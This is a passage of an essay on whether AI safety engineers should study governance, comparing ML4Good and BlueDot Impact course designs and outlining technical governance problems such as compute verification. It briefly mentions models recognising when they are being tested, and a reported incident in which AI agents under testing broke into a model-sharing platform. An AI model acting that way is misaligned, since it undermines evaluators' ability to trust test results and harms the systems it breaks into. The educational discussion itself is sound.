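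Finally, a requirement makes sense only if asking a colleague is a poor substitute for study. It can be, if the engineer doesn't realise there is anything to ask. The Edinburgh Futures Institute describes car designers who wrongly assumed that seatbelts and crash-test dummies designed for the average man would protect women equally well, and engineers who failed to make sure that pulse oximeters were accurate for darker-skinned patients. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* summarises research on a similar failure in computer science, where people who defined fairness without its social context produced ineffective and potentially harmful fixes. A specialist colleague is little help in such cases, because the mistake is in a design choice that looks purely technical. However, the car designers lacked knowledge of the people who would use their product, and a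 course on AI regulation or compute governance would not necessarily teach AI engineers about the people who will use theirs.

The two-month example shows what the extra premise adds. Suppose the engineer can develop either her strong method or a weaker one that causes no delay and cuts a model's risk by a quarter. If her company has a short lead and no rule binds its rival, the weaker method is better, with an overall risk of 2.2% compared with 3.0%. If a rule will make both companies use whatever she develops, the strong method is better, at 1.3% compared with about 2%. Which method she should develop therefore depends on whether a rule is coming. A colleague on the policy team could tell her this in five minutes, but only if she has such a colleague and thinks to ask.

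## The case for separate tracks

The engineer with the two-month method needed a colleague who could tell her whether a rule was coming. People who favour separate tracks think a programme can train such colleagues better by teaching a few people policy in depth than by teaching every engineer a little of it. They also think the engineer will be more useful if she spends her time on alignment research instead of studying policy.

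Few course designers openly argue for separate tracks. BlueDot Impact came close with its earlier governance course, which was aimed at people who research or decide policy and required no programming or machine learning. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance* lists technologists "pivoting into policy" who need frameworks for regulatory strategy among its intended participants, which suggests that engineers need those frameworks only when they change careers.

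In other cases, one has to infer the position from how a course or guide is designed. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, a two-week programme in summer 2025, was for people new to mechanistic interpretability and expected them to know the basics of AI safety already. Its organisers may simply have left governance to that earlier study. Richard Ngo, who designed the 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals course, divides his *AGI safety career advice* into general mindset, alignment research and governance work. He evidently sees the last two as different careers, but he included a week on governance in the course.

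### Specialisation

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less of her other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose an engineer can produce six good evaluations a year or three policy briefs, and a policy analyst can produce one evaluation or two briefs. The engineer is better at both, but she gives up two evaluations for each brief she writes, while the analyst gives up only half of one. If each spends half the year on each task, together they produce 3.5 evaluations and 2.5 briefs. If the analyst writes briefs all year and the engineer spends two months on them, they produce the same 2.5 briefs and five evaluations.

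Even some people who want much more governance work accept the premise. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance* argues that effective altruists, a movement that has supplied many AI safety researchers, put too much into alignment and too little into campaigning for regulation. It grants that their advantage lies in technical work, but objects that much alignment research also makes models more capable, and that outsiders can contribute less because the best models are inside a few companies. These are reasons to value technical work less relative to policy work, but they don't change who is relatively better at each.

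Comparative advantage is a reason to leave policy work to specialists, but a week on governance isn't meant to turn engineers into policy analysts. To justify dropping it from the syllabus, one also has to assume that the three hours an engineer might spend on EU rules would do more good as technical practice. That is plausible in a crowded four-week bootcamp but much less obvious in a university degree.

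The same distinction weakens a common argument against specialisation. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* argues that even purely technical solutions need input from policy, law and governance before anyone can deploy them, but a lawyer can provide that input rather than the engineer.

### Skills that a reading week does not teach

Policy work also requires practice in skills that a technical course has no reason to teach. ML4Good, a nonprofit that runs AI safety bootcamps, included policy analysis, communication training and public speaking in the schedule for its governance bootcamp, according to its *ML4G is launching its first ever Governance bootcamp* (2025). An engineer who spends one week on readings about export controls doesn't practise any of these skills.

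Governance can take a long time to study. Deep Dive, an advanced AI policy course from the European network ENAIS, has eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading beforehand, so the reading alone takes 16 to 32 hours. There are also three optional sessions, followed by at least three weeks of project work. The course's designers had noticed that people who finished introductory governance courses knew the basics but couldn't navigate international regulation and its geopolitics. People who launch an advanced course naturally believe that learners need one, but the gap they describe was among people who had already taken a whole governance course, and a single session will leave engineers with a much larger gap.

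This is a good argument against expecting engineers to be policy experts. It doesn't show that a single session is worthless, just as the existence of medical school doesn't make first-aid training worthless.

The claim that governance needs different teachers is weaker. The person who created ML4Good's original curriculum was also due to teach at its first governance bootcamp. ML4Good also invited Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to a general bootcamp in Singapore as an outside speaker on governance. A technical programme can bring in a specialist for an afternoon, but relying on guests would be harder if it wanted law and policy in every unit.

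### How ML4Good arrived at two tracks

ML4Good began in France in 2022, according to Carolina Oliveira, who worked for the organisation until 2025. She told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that its founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and found that the bootcamp cost the least per new person who committed to AI safety full-time.

ML4Good's early camps were heavily technical. For a UK camp in spring 2024, it asked for relatively strong coding experience and planned seven days of deep learning, followed by three on research literature in areas such as interpretability and adversarial robustness. By that summer, it was asking only for "some coding experience" and had added "exploring governance" to its camp description. *Reflections on ML4Good*, by a participant in the 2024 German camp, describes that camp as roughly half technical and half non-technical. The non-technical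 half included forecasting and scalable oversight as well as governance methods.

A typical day at the UK camp in September 2024 ran from 9:00 to 19:30. According to *ML4Good AI safety bootcamp experience report*, the day began with two hours of lectures, usually one technical and one conceptual, and then participants applied the material in coding notebooks, alone or in pairs. They had another lecture and a workshop after lunch, and spent the evening on discussion, questions and feedback. Governance was one of the conceptual topics. Sessions were voluntary, but nearly everyone went to all of them.

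Both participants had reservations about the breadth. The one in Germany kept using feedback forms to ask for more technical content. The one in the UK warned that somebody already set on interpretability would spend 95% of the camp on other topics, though these included reinforcement learning and evaluations as well as governance.

ML4Good kept technical and governance training together. In its spring 2025 camps, participants built GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch, and the camps also offered sessions on corporate and international governance. Oliveira said the organisers had broadened the curriculum to help people make informed choices about what to work on, as well as gain technical skills. This is a reason to introduce engineers to governance.

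The first governance bootcamp followed in July 2025. Oliveira wanted it to reach people whom a coding course would not suit, such as think-tank staff, people with government experience, and "super-connectors". She didn't say that engineers should be spared governance. ML4Good split its programme to reach a second audience, so its example supports separate tracks less than it first appears to. A bootcamp costs ML4Good about €30,000 on average, far more than adding a few governance sessions to an existing camp would, so the second track makes sense mainly if it brings in new people.

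ML4Good (2026) now offers eight-day residential camps for about 20 people in each track. The table combines its 2026 descriptions with reports on the content of particular camps.

| | Technical track | Governance & Strategy track |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Roles needing some technical AI safety expertise | Policy, governance, strategy, operations, media, field-building |
| Background | Some technical background | None technical required at the first camp, 2025 |
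| Content | Lectures, coding and discussion (2025 camps) | Lectures and discussion on how models work, evaluations, laws and compute governance (May 2026) |
| Material from the other subject | Sessions on corporate and international governance (2025); share not published | About 40% of the curriculum (2025) |

Applicants to either track should already have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, a university course or a lot of reading. In spring 2026 ML4Good also assigned 10 to 20 hours of preparation. Oliveira described a selection process that drew 130 to 150 applications per round. The organisers interviewed about 40 people for 15 minutes each and accepted 20, giving more weight to motivation and plans than to technical background.

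ML4Good's 2026 announcements define the technical track by the jobs it leads to and don't list its sessions. The best guide to how much governance remains in it is therefore the Singapore camp of September 2025, held two months after the first governance bootcamp. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore* (2025) describes days of lectures, hands-on work and discussion. Besides Emborg's contribution, the camp included about ten hours for a final project, and some participants chose governance. The required preparation covered only the first three chapters of the AI Safety Atlas, and governance is in the fourth. An engineer at that camp would have encountered governance but could have skipped most of it.

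### Rules that differ between countries and change

The fourteen people at the Singapore camp came from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan. A required session on EU law would have taught all of them a foreign system, and a session on their own rules would have had to cover seven systems. The designers of Deep Dive had the same problem when they considered adopting an existing curriculum on AI law as it stood. They judged that it would best serve legal professionals in the United States, so they wrote their own with a global scope.

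The rules also change. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon* (2026), by a project manager who took the governance track in May, lists what participants studied: the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, the frontier AI laws of California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act), and a federal executive order of December 2025 aimed at overriding state laws. None of these was in force in 2021, so an engineer trained then could not have learned them. The conflict between state and federal government was still unsettled when participants studied it in May 2026.

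So a course that taught governance in 2021 should now look badly out of date. The 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals course is a fair test, because it was designed mainly for people with technical backgrounds and set four governance readings, with a suggested time of 125 minutes.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* is an overview of the field and how it might matter. The course highlighted his case for field-building, which means preparing enough knowledgeable people to give good advice when important decisions arise. An engineer could use the overview to learn what kinds of problems governance people work on, but the case for field-building would help her less unless she was thinking of joining them.

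The second reading, the opening of Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, treats governance as an attempt to prevent cooperation failures. In these failures, parties that could all gain from an agreement end up in a damaging conflict, for instance because they can't make credible promises. This idea may be more useful to engineers now than in 2021. Someone who builds AI agents that negotiate with other companies' agents has to decide what their own agents may promise and how the other side can check those promises.

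Luke Muehlhauser's review of grants by the funder Open Philanthropy is the most out of date. It identified useful governance work up to 2020, so an engineer today would read it as history. But it took up only 15 of the 125 minutes.

Participants spent nearly half the time on Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is in it. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. The assigned part stopped before his discussion of preventive policing, so participants read more about the danger than about his most contentious remedy. An engineer deciding whether to release a tool could still ask, as Bostrom does, what happens if it is cheap, widely available and impossible to take back.

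Measured by reading time, about an eighth of the material is plainly out of date. The readings that lasted did so because they were frameworks rather than statutes. The 2023 governance syllabus that Reynolds annotated in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* has both kinds of material. It included Dafoe's research agenda, which was five years old, and Muehlhauser's tentative ideas for US policy, which were only months old. The policy ideas were tied to one country's political situation in a way that the agenda was not.

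Technical teaching also goes out of date. The 2021 course gave a week to methods for learning from human data, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It had no week on AI control or on models that recognise when they are being tested, both of which the Lyon participants covered on the governance track. ML4Good updates its programme between camps for this reason. If rapid change were enough to disqualify a subject, it would disqualify much of alignment too. A supporter of separate tracks can answer that an engineer who builds GPT-2 gains skills that outlast the model, whereas someone who memorises a compliance date has learned nothing lasting if the date changes. That seems right, but it is an argument against memorising dates rather than against studying governance.

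A problem for supporters of a requirement is that the governance material that lasts doesn't answer engineers' everyday legal questions. All four readings together would not settle the EU question about a fine-tuned model, and the material that would settle it is the most likely to change. A course designer who wants the governance content to last will teach frameworks, but these will do little to help engineers comply with the law, so the designer has to justify them by how they help engineers choose what to research.

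### A little knowledge

A short session might also do harm by making engineers overconfident, though none of these programmes gives this as its reason for leaving governance out. For example, an engineer might remember from a course that the EU's provider rule doesn't cover small fine-tuning runs like hers, conclude that her company has no legal duties, and never ask a lawyer, who would have told her about a different law.

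Whether such cases outweigh the benefits depends on how many engineers start asking for help and how many stop. Suppose 100 engineers each run into a legal question, and without any teaching 40 of them notice it and ask. A session leads another 30 to ask, but 10 of the original 40 now trust their memory instead of asking. Sixty engineers ask, so the session has helped. If 35 of the original 40 had stopped asking, only 35 engineers would ask, and the session would have made things worse. These numbers are invented, and the argument is incomplete without real ones.

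Written accounts by ML4Good participants give the worry little support. The participant in the 2024 German camp says ten days will not make anyone an expert in technical AI safety, or "even remotely competent". The project manager in Lyon says much the same about seven days, but values the vocabulary gained. Both came away with a realistic idea of what they didn't know. But people who write thoughtful public reports may be more self-aware than average. Both were also judging their grasp of technical material, where a failed coding exercise or a difficult paper soon exposes ignorance, whereas an engineer who misunderstands a statute may not find out for years.

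The objection is also usually applied in only one direction. Programme designers teach policy people some machine learning so that they can talk sensibly to engineers, and seldom worry that a lecture on transformers will make them overconfident. If that short introduction is safe, supporters of separate tracks have to explain why a short introduction to policy is dangerous for engineers. The most promising explanation is that engineers make legally important decisions themselves, while policy analysts don't train models. Even so, a teacher could reduce the danger by spending the session on how to recognise a legal question and whom to ask.

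### What separation costs

Separate tracks make people choose early. ML4Good (2026) asks applicants on its summer 2026 form which bootcamp or bootcamps they are applying for, before teaching them anything. Someone with a computer science degree will probably choose the technical one, because it sounds like more of what they already do. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* advises people early in their careers against aiming for one specific job, and choosing a track without knowing about the alternative is a step towards doing that.

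Mixed camps can change people's minds. One participant, who wrote the Singapore report, had not been confident about whether or how to enter AI safety, and left thinking that even non-technical work such as field-building was a way to contribute. They might never have encountered that idea at a strictly technical camp. ML4Good expects applicants to have studied beforehand, which reduces this risk because they may already have sampled both subjects, but a purely technical introduction would also meet that expectation.

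The other disadvantage arises later, when the two groups have to work together. Specialisation helped the engineer and the analyst in the earlier example because each could use what the other produced. Suppose instead that the engineer reports that a model failed a hacking test, and the analyst tells a regulator that the model cannot hack. The Lyon participants would have known to ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. Or suppose the regulator wants to know what the model can do with internet access and outside tools, but the engineer, who has never thought about who reads her results, tested it without them. The analyst may then have no use for her evaluation, even if it is excellent.

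It is unclear how far apart the groups already are. Byrnes had the impression that alignment researchers talk about governance constantly. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* finds little discussion of it on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write. These could both be true if researchers discuss governance in conversation but publish on interpretability.

ML4Good has dealt with half of the problem. About 40% of its governance curriculum comes from the technical one, so its policy students learn a good deal of the engineers' language. CeSIA also lists the first governance bootcamp among the courses that used its textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, so the two groups share a textbook. One argument for this imbalance is that nobody can write sensible rules about evaluations without knowing what an evaluation is, whereas an engineer can build one without having read a law. But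 that engineer then depends on a policy analyst to notice when she has tested the wrong thing, and the analyst may not see her work until it is finished.

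## A shared introduction followed by separate courses

A programme could teach everyone the same introduction, then teach engineers and policy students separately. The two groups would share some vocabulary, students could try both subjects before choosing, and nobody would have to take the other group's advanced courses.

AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course Richard Ngo designed in 2021, and its successor, BlueDot Impact, have tried several versions of a shared introduction followed by separate courses. BlueDot grew out of Effective Altruism Cambridge, which ran the original course.

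### Governance as the last topic, 2021 to 2024

In 2021, governance filled week 7, the last week of readings. The organisers put participants in discussion groups with people of similar backgrounds, so an engineer would mostly have discussed governance with other engineers. On 29 November 2021 they released a curriculum for a separate governance track, which meant the technical course no longer had to serve people who wanted to study policy in depth.

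The technical course soon covered less governance. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* for 2022 divided week 7 between governance, careers and agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically how an AI system reasons about a world it is part of. The core governance readings fell from 125 minutes to 50. These covered strategy and building up the field, and Ngo referred anyone who wanted to evaluate particular policies to the governance track. But he included discussion questions suited to engineers, such as how technical work could make governance easier or harder, and when people with technical backgrounds should consider going into government.

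By early 2023 a discussion group could skip governance, the default topic for week 7, and study agent foundations instead. Reynolds writes in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that he preferred governance but the group he was leading chose agent foundations. Saving time doesn't explain the choice, since he estimates that the agent foundations readings took 100 minutes and the governance readings took 80. One group's choice can't show what most participants wanted, but it does show that technical learners sometimes leave governance out when they are free to. This option isn't apparent from the archived unit list in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, which gives governance and agent foundations as consecutive units, as if everyone had studied both.

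In March 2024 BlueDot Impact taught a session called "Technical governance approaches", the sixth of seven before the project phase. Three months later it moved AI control out of that session and into a new one. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) gives two reasons: control had been slightly out of place, and the session needed the room because there was so much governance to cover.

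Participants' reactions don't settle whether that was wise. In the same post, BlueDot quoted a machine learning engineer who had especially enjoyed discussing technical governance, but organisations choose which testimonials to publish. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 6% of responses to the end-of-course survey asked for more technical content, but his example, a request for technical exercises early in the course, has little to do with the governance session.

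Participants could also miss the session without losing their certificate. According to *AI Alignment Course*, BlueDot Impact's advertisement for the October 2024 round, they had to submit a project and attend at least six of the eight taught sessions.

### The modular proposal

In September 2024, Adam Jones proposed on BlueDot Impact's blog that the organisation split its alignment and governance courses into smaller pieces. He called this "a proposal, not a plan". At the time, each course had four weeks of icebreaker and introductory material, four weeks on its own subject and five weeks of project work.

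Jones estimated that the two courses shared almost two-thirds of their content, counting the project weeks as shared. Jones admits that this is debatable, since a student could do a different project each time. Without the projects, the overlap is about half, or four weeks of eight. Many students took both courses. Some complained that the repetition bored them, and others hesitated to apply for a second course because of it.

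Most of his other reasons were about enrolment and workload:

- People might wait three months for the next round and lose interest.
- Long courses put applicants off and gave participants more time to drop out.
- Only about half the people who reached the application form from LinkedIn advertisements went on to apply.
- Staff had to maintain similar sessions in two places. Jones had the idea while designing a course on AI regulation, when he noticed that he was rewriting the same introduction again.

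His solution was an open online course called Introduction to Transformative AI. (Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Anyone could start at any time and work through five sessions alone, with automatically graded assignments. People who finished could take a shortened alignment or governance course, followed by an optional project course.

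| Session | Subject | Where the material came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How developers build AI systems | Alignment course |
| 2 | What systems they are building, and why | Alignment course |
| 3 | Risks of AI | Governance course |
| 4 | Benefits of AI | Governance course |
| 5 | What AI safety is | Mostly new |

The introduction contained almost no governance, although two of its sessions came from the governance course. Regulation and governance appeared in one learning objective of the last session, in a list of areas of AI safety that students should be able to describe. An engineer would have learned very little about what governments could do, and more about why AI might be dangerous.

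Jones also wanted to remove the governance session from the alignment course, arguing that this would make it easier to take the governance course afterwards. The complaints about repetition don't support removing it. The session repeated material only for people who took both courses, and it was the only governance session for everyone else on the alignment course.

Whether the change would have left engineers knowing more governance or less depends on how many of them went on to the governance course. Let $a$ be the share of alignment students who took the governance course under the old arrangement, and $b$ the share who would take it under the new one. Count the old session as one unit of governance teaching and the main part of the governance course as four. The average alignment student then got $1 + 4a$ units before the change and would get $4b$ after it, so the average rises only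 if

$$b - a > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

If 20% of alignment students had been taking both courses, for example, more than 45% would have to do so after the change. Even then, up to 55% would study no governance beyond the learning objective in the introduction. Supporters of separate tracks believe that a few engineers who know a lot about governance are worth more than many who know a little. The proposal might still be good if they are right, but Jones did not make that argument.

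He did worry that fewer people would do projects once the project phase became a separate course. When BlueDot earlier made projects closer to compulsory on the alignment course, it received more and better submissions, though Jones warned that many other changes to the project phase at the same time may have caused the improvement. The worry about lower participation also applies to governance. Each time a programme makes part of a course separate, participants have to decide again whether to take it, and some won't.

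He left open whether people who already knew the introductory material could go straight to the alignment or governance course, perhaps after an assessment. If so, machine learning engineers would be among the most likely to skip the introduction, since two of its five sessions explain how AI systems work and who is building them.

### What BlueDot carried out

BlueDot Impact adopted the idea of a shared introduction but not the open format. Its *Intro to Transformative AI* describes a five-day course that first ran from 2 to 6 December 2024. The course had 20 places, people had to apply, and an expert led each discussion. The first two units had nearly the same titles as the first two sessions in Jones's proposal, and the third was about the promise of AI.

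In early 2025, BlueDot Impact ran two five-day courses that built on the introduction, the *AI Alignment Fast-Track* and the *AI Governance Fast-Track*. Both listed completing Intro to Transformative AI "or equivalent" among their entry requirements. This is the closest BlueDot has come to making technical and policy learners take the same first course.

The words "or equivalent" let engineers skip the introduction. The alignment page recommended it to people who did not yet understand neural networks and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. A machine learning engineer could reasonably have decided that her job was equivalent, and so missed the sessions on risks and benefits. The arrangement was short-lived, because both fast-tracks held their final round in the last week of February 2025.

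There is no sign that BlueDot Impact removed the governance session from the longer alignment course. *Technical governance approaches* was still online as Unit 7 in December 2025, but it may have been an old page that nobody had taken down, so it is weak evidence that anyone was still teaching the session.

By the time the fast-tracks ended, BlueDot was already reconsidering all its courses. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and its results in mathematics and coding surprised many experts. BlueDot concluded that progress would not slow down and that its courses were not comprehensive enough. Its staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and announced a new set of courses in 2025.

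They organised the new courses around "defence in depth", the practice of building several independent safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. A nuclear reactor, for example, has both a backup cooling system and a containment vessel. BlueDot described five layers of defence for AI:

- preventing anyone from training dangerous models
- detecting dangerous capabilities
- constraining what a dangerous model can do
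- making society able to withstand an attack
- adapting to the changes that AI brings

Compute governance, domestic regulation and treaties were its examples of prevention.

The plan had four parallel foundational tracks: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Defensive Engineering for people who build resilient infrastructure, and Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers. AGI Strategy was not an introduction to the other three. The only course everyone might share was a two-hour starter course called Future of AI.

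In its announcement, BlueDot Impact wrote that governance was required for all five layers, and technical safety for at least detection and constraint, but it did not require engineers to study governance. Its reason for training so many kinds of specialist was that nobody knows which layers will work. This is a stronger argument for specialisation than the usual one about efficiency, because it applies even if an engineer would make a good policy analyst. If the field can't tell whether treaties or monitoring will work, it needs people who are very good at each. But people have to choose which layer to work on, and they can't choose well if they have only heard about one. That would be a reason to teach everyone all five layers briefly before they specialise.

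### The courses in 2026

BlueDot planned four parallel tracks but now uses one course, AGI Strategy, as a shared introduction. According to BlueDot Impact, its other main courses are Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity, which leaves out the planned Defensive Engineering track. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes three intended groups: experts in fields such as policy and engineering who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical or governance roles who want "the strategic picture first", and ambitious newcomers.

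The table lists the units of the three AI courses, taken from BlueDot's outlines. BlueDot published the outlines for the two specialised courses in May 2026 and the one for AGI Strategy in September.

| Unit | AGI Strategy | Technical AI Safety | Frontier AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Race to AGI | The technical challenge with AI | State of Play at the Frontier |
| 2 | Drivers of AI Progress | Training safer models | Power, Windows, and Dependencies |
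| 3 | Pathways to Harm | Detecting danger | The Proposal Landscape |
| 4 | Strategies for the AGI Transition | Understanding AI | Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit |
| 5 | Start Contributing | Minimising harm | Contested Questions in AI Governance |
| 6 | None | Start contributing | Finding Your Leverage Point |

Engineers on BlueDot Impact's technical course encounter governance mainly during an hour on company safety testing in the third unit. For that hour, they can choose between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The last unit also lists policy fellowships among the possible next steps.

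Engineers who start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course learn more about why governments and companies find it hard to act. According to the course outline, the first unit has a lesson on competition and coordination problems and another on how to respond to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a platform for sharing models. The third unit has a lesson on authoritarianism, and the fourth has one on pacing AI development and alternative strategies. This material is most relevant to international coordination, but it also bears on the argument that other dangers would remain even if AI were aligned. An engineer who had studied it would be better prepared to ask how a two-month delay affects a race between companies.

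BlueDot Impact often revises its *AGI Strategy* course. An earlier 2026 outline had a unit on defence in depth, with a 30-minute lesson on preventing dangerous AI training, which is where the 2025 plan put compute governance and regulation. The September outline has no lesson with that title. The readings may have moved elsewhere, but the designer of a technical course shouldn't leave out compute governance on the assumption that the shared introduction covers it, unless someone checks the introduction each time it changes.

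A shared introduction also has to suit people who may never train a model. Participants in the 2024 MATS discussions could ask which technical research would make a scaling policy work better because they were all researchers. AGI Strategy can't rely on that background, since its recent participants have included people from policy, law and medicine. But they meet in groups of about eight, and if the groups are mixed, an engineer might come away knowing a future policy analyst whom she could ask about a legal question. That was less likely in the 2021 course, which grouped similar people together.

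BlueDot Impact advises technical applicants to take AGI Strategy first, saying they will get more out of their technical course if they know how technical safety fits into the wider effort. It also expects them to understand roughly how developers train language models, and suggests a two-hour course for anyone who doesn't.

### Whether engineers can take governance afterwards

In arguing for dropping the governance session, Jones assumed that alignment students could easily take the governance course later. BlueDot Impact's current page for that course seems to support this assumption, since it lists technical people first among the intended participants.

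Much of the first unit should be familiar to engineers. BlueDot Impact's outline includes lessons on how evaluations are supposed to reduce risk, on the evaluation organisation METR, and on system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and limits. Later lessons cover how to handle powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and whether and when to slow frontier development. In May 2026 the outline still listed three of the five contested questions, including the one on international governance, as works in progress.

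Getting a place is harder than the list of participants suggests. BlueDot Impact's *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* (2026) reports that the organisation rejects about 75% of applicants. BlueDot wants people who have already started to engage with frontier AI governance, will act on what they learn within six months, and have a good chance of joining the institutions that govern frontier AI. An engineer who plans to stay in interpretability and only wants to understand the rules better would be a weak candidate. Even if every technical student applied and they did as well as the average applicant, only about a quarter would get in.

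BlueDot has good reasons to be selective, since teaching places are limited and a course that leads people into policy jobs should choose people who want those jobs. But a selective course is a poor substitute for a session that every engineer attends. An engineer who was turned away could still read the material alone, but she could have done that if the course didn't exist.

BlueDot's pages are also inconsistent about whether policy learners must take the shared introduction, AGI Strategy. In the admissions post, completing it is a prerequisite but doesn't guarantee a place. BlueDot Impact's course summary, online in July 2026, only recommends it, and the current course page requires no earlier course. If selectors follow the admissions post, AGI Strategy is compulsory for people going into governance and optional for engineers.

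### Why policy learners had to study alignment

BlueDot's earlier governance course also required more of policy learners than the alignment course required of engineers. The first three of its eight taught weeks in 2023 covered machine learning, catastrophic risks and the difficulty of making AI safe. Learners read about neural networks, gradient descent and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. They also read an argument for more technical alignment work.

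By the reading times Reynolds lists, those three weeks took 260 of 695 minutes, or 37%. In his list for the alignment course earlier that year, governance took 80 of 650 minutes, or 12%, and no time if a group chose agent foundations. These percentages are approximate because his lists include some readings he added himself, but the difference is large.

The 2025 fast-tracks had a similar imbalance. Applicants to the governance fast-track were supposed to understand both neural networks and how a bill becomes a law, while applicants to the alignment one needed machine learning but no knowledge of policy.

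The most obvious explanation, which also fits ML4Good's governance bootcamp, is that policy work depends on technical knowledge more than technical work depends on policy knowledge. For example, one of the 2023 governance readings was about monitoring computer chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and someone who doesn't know what a training run is can't follow it. But this explains the week on machine learning better than it explains the week on why AI safety is difficult.

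That week was probably also meant to show policy learners why people were proposing strict regulation of AI models, which required understanding the technical problem first. Its readings argued that safety is hard to measure and that too few people were working on alignment. Someone who believes that companies will easily make their models safe has less reason to support strict regulation.

If companies leave some worthwhile safety methods unused, as the adoption argument claims, the same reasoning applies to engineers. A course designer who requires alignment readings so that policy people can see the point of regulation should also consider requiring some governance readings so that engineers can see what would make companies use their work. This matters less for junior engineers whose managers choose their problems, but many BlueDot students have no such manager yet, because they take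 the course to find out what to work on.

History may also have played a part. The technical course came first, and people who cared about alignment built the governance course from the same starting point. They may naturally have treated alignment as background everyone needed and governance as one way to address it.

The imbalance has shrunk since 2023. Frontier AI Governance now requires only some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks, and much of the introductory material has moved to AGI Strategy. Neither specialised course devotes several weeks to the other's subject.

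### How many engineers take the optional courses

Whether this arrangement works depends on what share of BlueDot Impact's technical students have taken AGI Strategy or a governance course, a figure BlueDot does not give on its course pages. It mentions engineers among recent AGI Strategy participants, alongside teachers, lawyers and community organisers, but does not say how many engineers took part or which of them went on to the technical course.

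The older evidence is only suggestive. Jones wrote in 2024 that many students took both courses, but he gave no figure and didn't say whether they were engineers adding governance or policy people adding alignment. Reynolds had the impression that most participants in the early 2023 alignment course were technical, but his account of what they did when free to choose covers only one group.

BlueDot could probably work out how many technical students already take AGI Strategy, since it handles applications for all of these courses. If 90 of every 100 do, making it compulsory would reach only ten more. If 30 do, it would reach up to 70 more, but some of those would leave rather than add 25 hours to a 30-hour course.

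## Teaching engineers only the technical side of governance

A course designer who doesn't want to add a 25-hour policy course to a technical track could teach engineers only the parts of governance they might have to build. Engineers would learn how to test a model for a regulator, count the computation used to train it, or check another company's count. They could leave liability law, treaties and the merits of export controls to other people.

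Engineers already have most of the skills needed for the technical side of governance, so it is the easiest governance content to fit into an alignment course. But the course designer needs a definition that separates it from the safety work the course already teaches.

### What the field includes

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024, revised 2025), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues define the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, unless it also supports governance. By this definition, training a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks is safety work, while building a test that lets an outside auditor check whether the model refuses is technical governance, even if the same engineer does both.

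Technical governance can show officials where they need a rule, help them choose between rules, or make a rule enforceable. Someone who tracks progress in AI video generation, for example, can warn officials about deepfakes early. Someone who finds a reliable way to test a model without seeing its internals makes it easier for outside auditors to enforce safety requirements.

Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid of six capacities and four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The table gives examples for two of the targets.

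| Capacity | Compute | Models and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Tell what kind of work a cluster is doing | Test reliably what a model can do |
| Access | Give outside researchers computing power | Let outsiders examine a model |
| Verification | Check where chips are and what they ran | Check a developer's claims about a model |
| Security | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent theft of a model |

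The other two capacities apply to all four targets. Operationalization means turning goals and laws into technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring means following how AI is developing and who is involved.

One problem in the grid is how to classify computing work without spying on customers. A cloud company already records data such as how heavily each customer uses its chips. If it could tell from those records that a customer was training a large model, rather than running a finished one or simulating the climate, it could report the training run without reading the customer's code. But a customer who wants to hide a training run can add noise to the pattern of chip use, or split the run between several accounts or cloud companies. Chips and software also change, so a method that works now may fail by next year.

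Another problem is how a developer can prove what it ran. It might want to show a foreign government which chips it used and for how long, without revealing the model. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about the program it ran. The chip also returns a hash, a short code calculated from the run's input and output data. The developer keeps the data secret and can later prove the run was its own by producing the same hash. According to Reuel and colleagues, existing chips lack the firmware for this, and the method could slow the largest runs too much.

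Alternatively, the developer can save hashed snapshots of the model during training and record the training process. A computing cluster that both sides trust then checks whether that process would have produced those snapshots. This is difficult because training involves randomness, so repeating an honestly recorded process may not reproduce the snapshots exactly. Somebody also has to build a cluster that rival governments both trust. Governments could also misuse some of these tools to watch people who use powerful chips for legitimate purposes.

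Reuel and colleagues recommend both problems to people in machine learning theory, cryptography and hardware engineering. They direct people in applied machine learning to other topics, such as evaluations and outside access to models. Many people in alignment courses have an applied background, so a course designer would have to choose from the grid rather than teach all of it.

### A rule with a compute threshold

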